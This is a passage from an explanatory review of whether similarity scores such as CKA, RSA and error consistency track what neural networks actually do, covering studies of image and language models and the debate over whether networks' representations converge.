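A more direct method is to sort the inputs by whether two networks agree on them, then score each group separately. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) did this for ImageNet. The networks' activations were more similar on images they labelled differently than on images they labelled the same, as measured by scores that use all the images in a group at once.

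In the paper, networks with more adversarial training also had more similar representations but disagreed more in their predictions. The paper concludes that other parts of the networks must diverge. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which may explain some of the disagreement. On other datasets, adversarial training had no clear relationship with similarity.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report a similar pattern in language models. They gave 14 models 800 problems that tested mathematics, science, common sense and the ability to recognize popular misconceptions. For each pair of models, they calculated CKA from the activations at the end of each question.

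| Problems included | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 0.897 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both models wrong | 0.959 |
| Same answer | 0.906 |
| Different answers | 0.951 |

CKA does not consistently indicate whether the models' outcomes match. Its value for problems that only one model got right lies between its values for problems both got right and problems both got wrong.

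Sample size may account for some of these differences. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA of two unrelated layers is above 0 and rises with the number of neurons per input. In a simple case with n inputs and d independent, equally strong neurons in each layer, this result implies a CKA of about d/(n + d). With 2,000 neurons and 200 inputs, the CKA would be about 0.91. The inflation is smaller in real layers, where a few strong signals dominate, but a group with fewer problems will still tend to have a higher CKA.

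Sample size cannot explain the difference in another of Usama and Chang's comparisons, because the two groups are almost the same size. CKA was 0.897 on 201 hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on 224 easy ones, which at least ten solved. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that successful models must work alike in arithmetic because there are few correct ways to do it, but they acknowledge that this needs a separate test. The groups within one subject may also be too small or unequal for a fair comparison.

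Training made the models less similar, lowering the average CKA between them from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612. The untrained models had learned nothing about the problems, so their similarity must have come from the architecture, the inputs and the bias of the score.

Other studies found networks that perform alike but differ internally. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compared four models of crystals. One of them, a transformer, had a CKA below 0.4 with the other three at the final layers, although simple readouts of the models' activations gave similar results. However, readouts with equal accuracy may still fail on different crystals. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) also measured how often networks' predictions differed, and concluded that the effects of training history can persist inside networks after their behaviour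 has become similar.

### Where scores and behaviour agree

RSA and κ led to the same conclusion in at least one study. Meding and colleagues repeated their comparison of ResNet-18 variants using RSA on the networks' last layers. As with κ, similarity changed little depending on whether the networks differed in seed, architecture or another training choice.

This is weaker support for RSA than it may appear. κ hardly varied between the training choices, so there was almost nothing for RSA to predict. The last layer also produces the scores for the 1,000 classes, so comparing it is close to comparing the answers themselves. Earlier layers might have given a different result. Usama and Chang found that similarity depended greatly on the layer. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875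 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found consistent trends between CKA and how language models behave when they interact with one another. The trends held for four versions of CKA and two ways of combining the layers, so they are unlikely to depend on a detail of the formula. However, shared training data may explain why models from one family have similar activations and behave alike.

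Johannes Mehrer and colleagues, who used RSA in 2020, were among those who found that copies of one network trained from different random seeds often have substantially different internal representations. Yet by the calculation from Jordan's data, two copies of a small ResNet share about 62% of their errors. Copies can evidently represent images quite differently and still misclassify many of the same ones.

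Geirhos and colleagues found only a weak relationship between κ and the Brain-Score measures, which similarly suggests that internal measures are weakly related to errors. However, the relationship could not have been much stronger on the cue-conflict and edge images because the networks' accuracies were unequal, and some of the Brain-Score values came from versions of the networks in other software libraries. Geirhos and colleagues also mention that, after suitable fitting, many different networks predict brain activity about equally well, which is in line with the high consistency between networks.

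Comparing dimensions separately might track behaviour better than combining everything into one score. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) splits the table of similarities between inputs into separate dimensions and tests each one, which detected weak dimensions that RSA tends to miss. In the worked example, such a method might separate v and w from the much stronger u. Researchers would still have to find out which dimensions each network uses for its answers.

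### Do networks converge?

Similarity scores are also the main evidence for the broader claim that networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed this convergence even for networks with different architectures and different kinds of data, such as images and text.

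John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, that a wide variety of learners, including people and machines, will find the same high-level concepts. For example, most predictions about a tree from a distance require only its position, height and species, not the details of its countless cells. A learner that has to make such predictions with limited memory would therefore have a reason to form the concept of a tree. The hypothesis concerns useful summaries of the world and does not require two learners to have similar activations in every respect.

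Gröger and colleagues tested whether the reported convergence could be an artefact of network size. More capable networks are usually wider and deeper. Greater width raises the CKA of even unrelated layers. Greater depth matters because many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so a high score becomes more likely by chance.

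To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network so that they no longer matched the other's. They recalculated the score for many different shuffles, repeating the search for the best pair of layers each time. A calibrated score is above 0 only if the real score exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones.

After calibration, the trend largely disappeared for global scores such as CKA, which depend on all the inputs together. It remained for local scores, which check whether an input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. The networks matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

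The two kinds of score can differ greatly for the same pair of networks. In the worked example, if there are enough photographs, a photograph's nearest neighbours have nearly the same u and v as it does in the first network, and nearly the same u and w in the second. With 1,000 photographs and ten neighbours each, the two networks would share only about half of their neighbours, although CKA is 0.9999. Local scores also have a much lower baseline, as two unrelated networks would share only about 1% of those neighbours by chance.

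Whether representations converge globally is still disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that calibrating the highest score over many layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so the trend's disappearance does not show that global convergence is absent. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that some scores compare distances while others compare only which inputs are close together, so the scores differ in more than whether they measure global or local structure.

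*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that even if networks' representations do converge, they need not converge on a single underlying reality. The networks might share a statistical model of the process that produced their data, or some of the apparent alignment might come from spurious correlations. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the convergence hypothesis would have to consider how networks use their representations in tasks.

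### Differing errors and shared concepts

When two equally accurate networks make different errors, they have not learned the same mapping from inputs to answers. ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN are a clear example, with an error consistency (κ) of 0.37. Such differences are evidence against the claim that capable networks converge on the same decisions, but they are much weaker evidence that the networks lack shared concepts.

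One reason is that networks can use the same concepts differently. Suppose both networks in the worked example represent u, v and w identically, but one still decides by v and the other by w. Then CKA is exactly 1, but κ is still 0. Similarly, SigLIP 2 misclassified different photographs when Volkov and colleagues changed only the phrases for ImageNet's classes.

Usama and Chang looked for information that language models share but do not use. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always predicting the more common outcome. Removing this information from the activations changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another. The three-point advantage is little evidence that the models share much of this information, though the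 method could miss information that a linear probe cannot detect.

Joining the features of ResNet-50 and CLIP-S improved accuracy, which is better evidence that networks differ in what they represent. It is unclear whether the two differed in any high-level concept. For example, they could share the concept of a dog but differ in the details that distinguish two terriers.

Shared errors do not establish shared concepts. Networks that learn from the same data may acquire the same gaps and wrong labels. Usama and Chang cite 2025 experiments by Zeyu Li and colleagues in which overlap in data and tasks made networks' representations more similar. "Trivial" and "impossible" images also raise κ, whatever concepts the networks have. κ was high even for networks that Meding and colleagues trained on pure noise.

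Goel and colleagues found that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes. Convergence as models improve could explain this, but so could shared training data, since developers of leading models use much of the same web text. A better test would use networks trained on separate data, give each a final layer trained on the same labels, and check whether κ rises with capability after accounting for item difficulty. The comparison of CLIP-S with ResNet-50 comes closest to this design, but one pair of networks can't show a trend.
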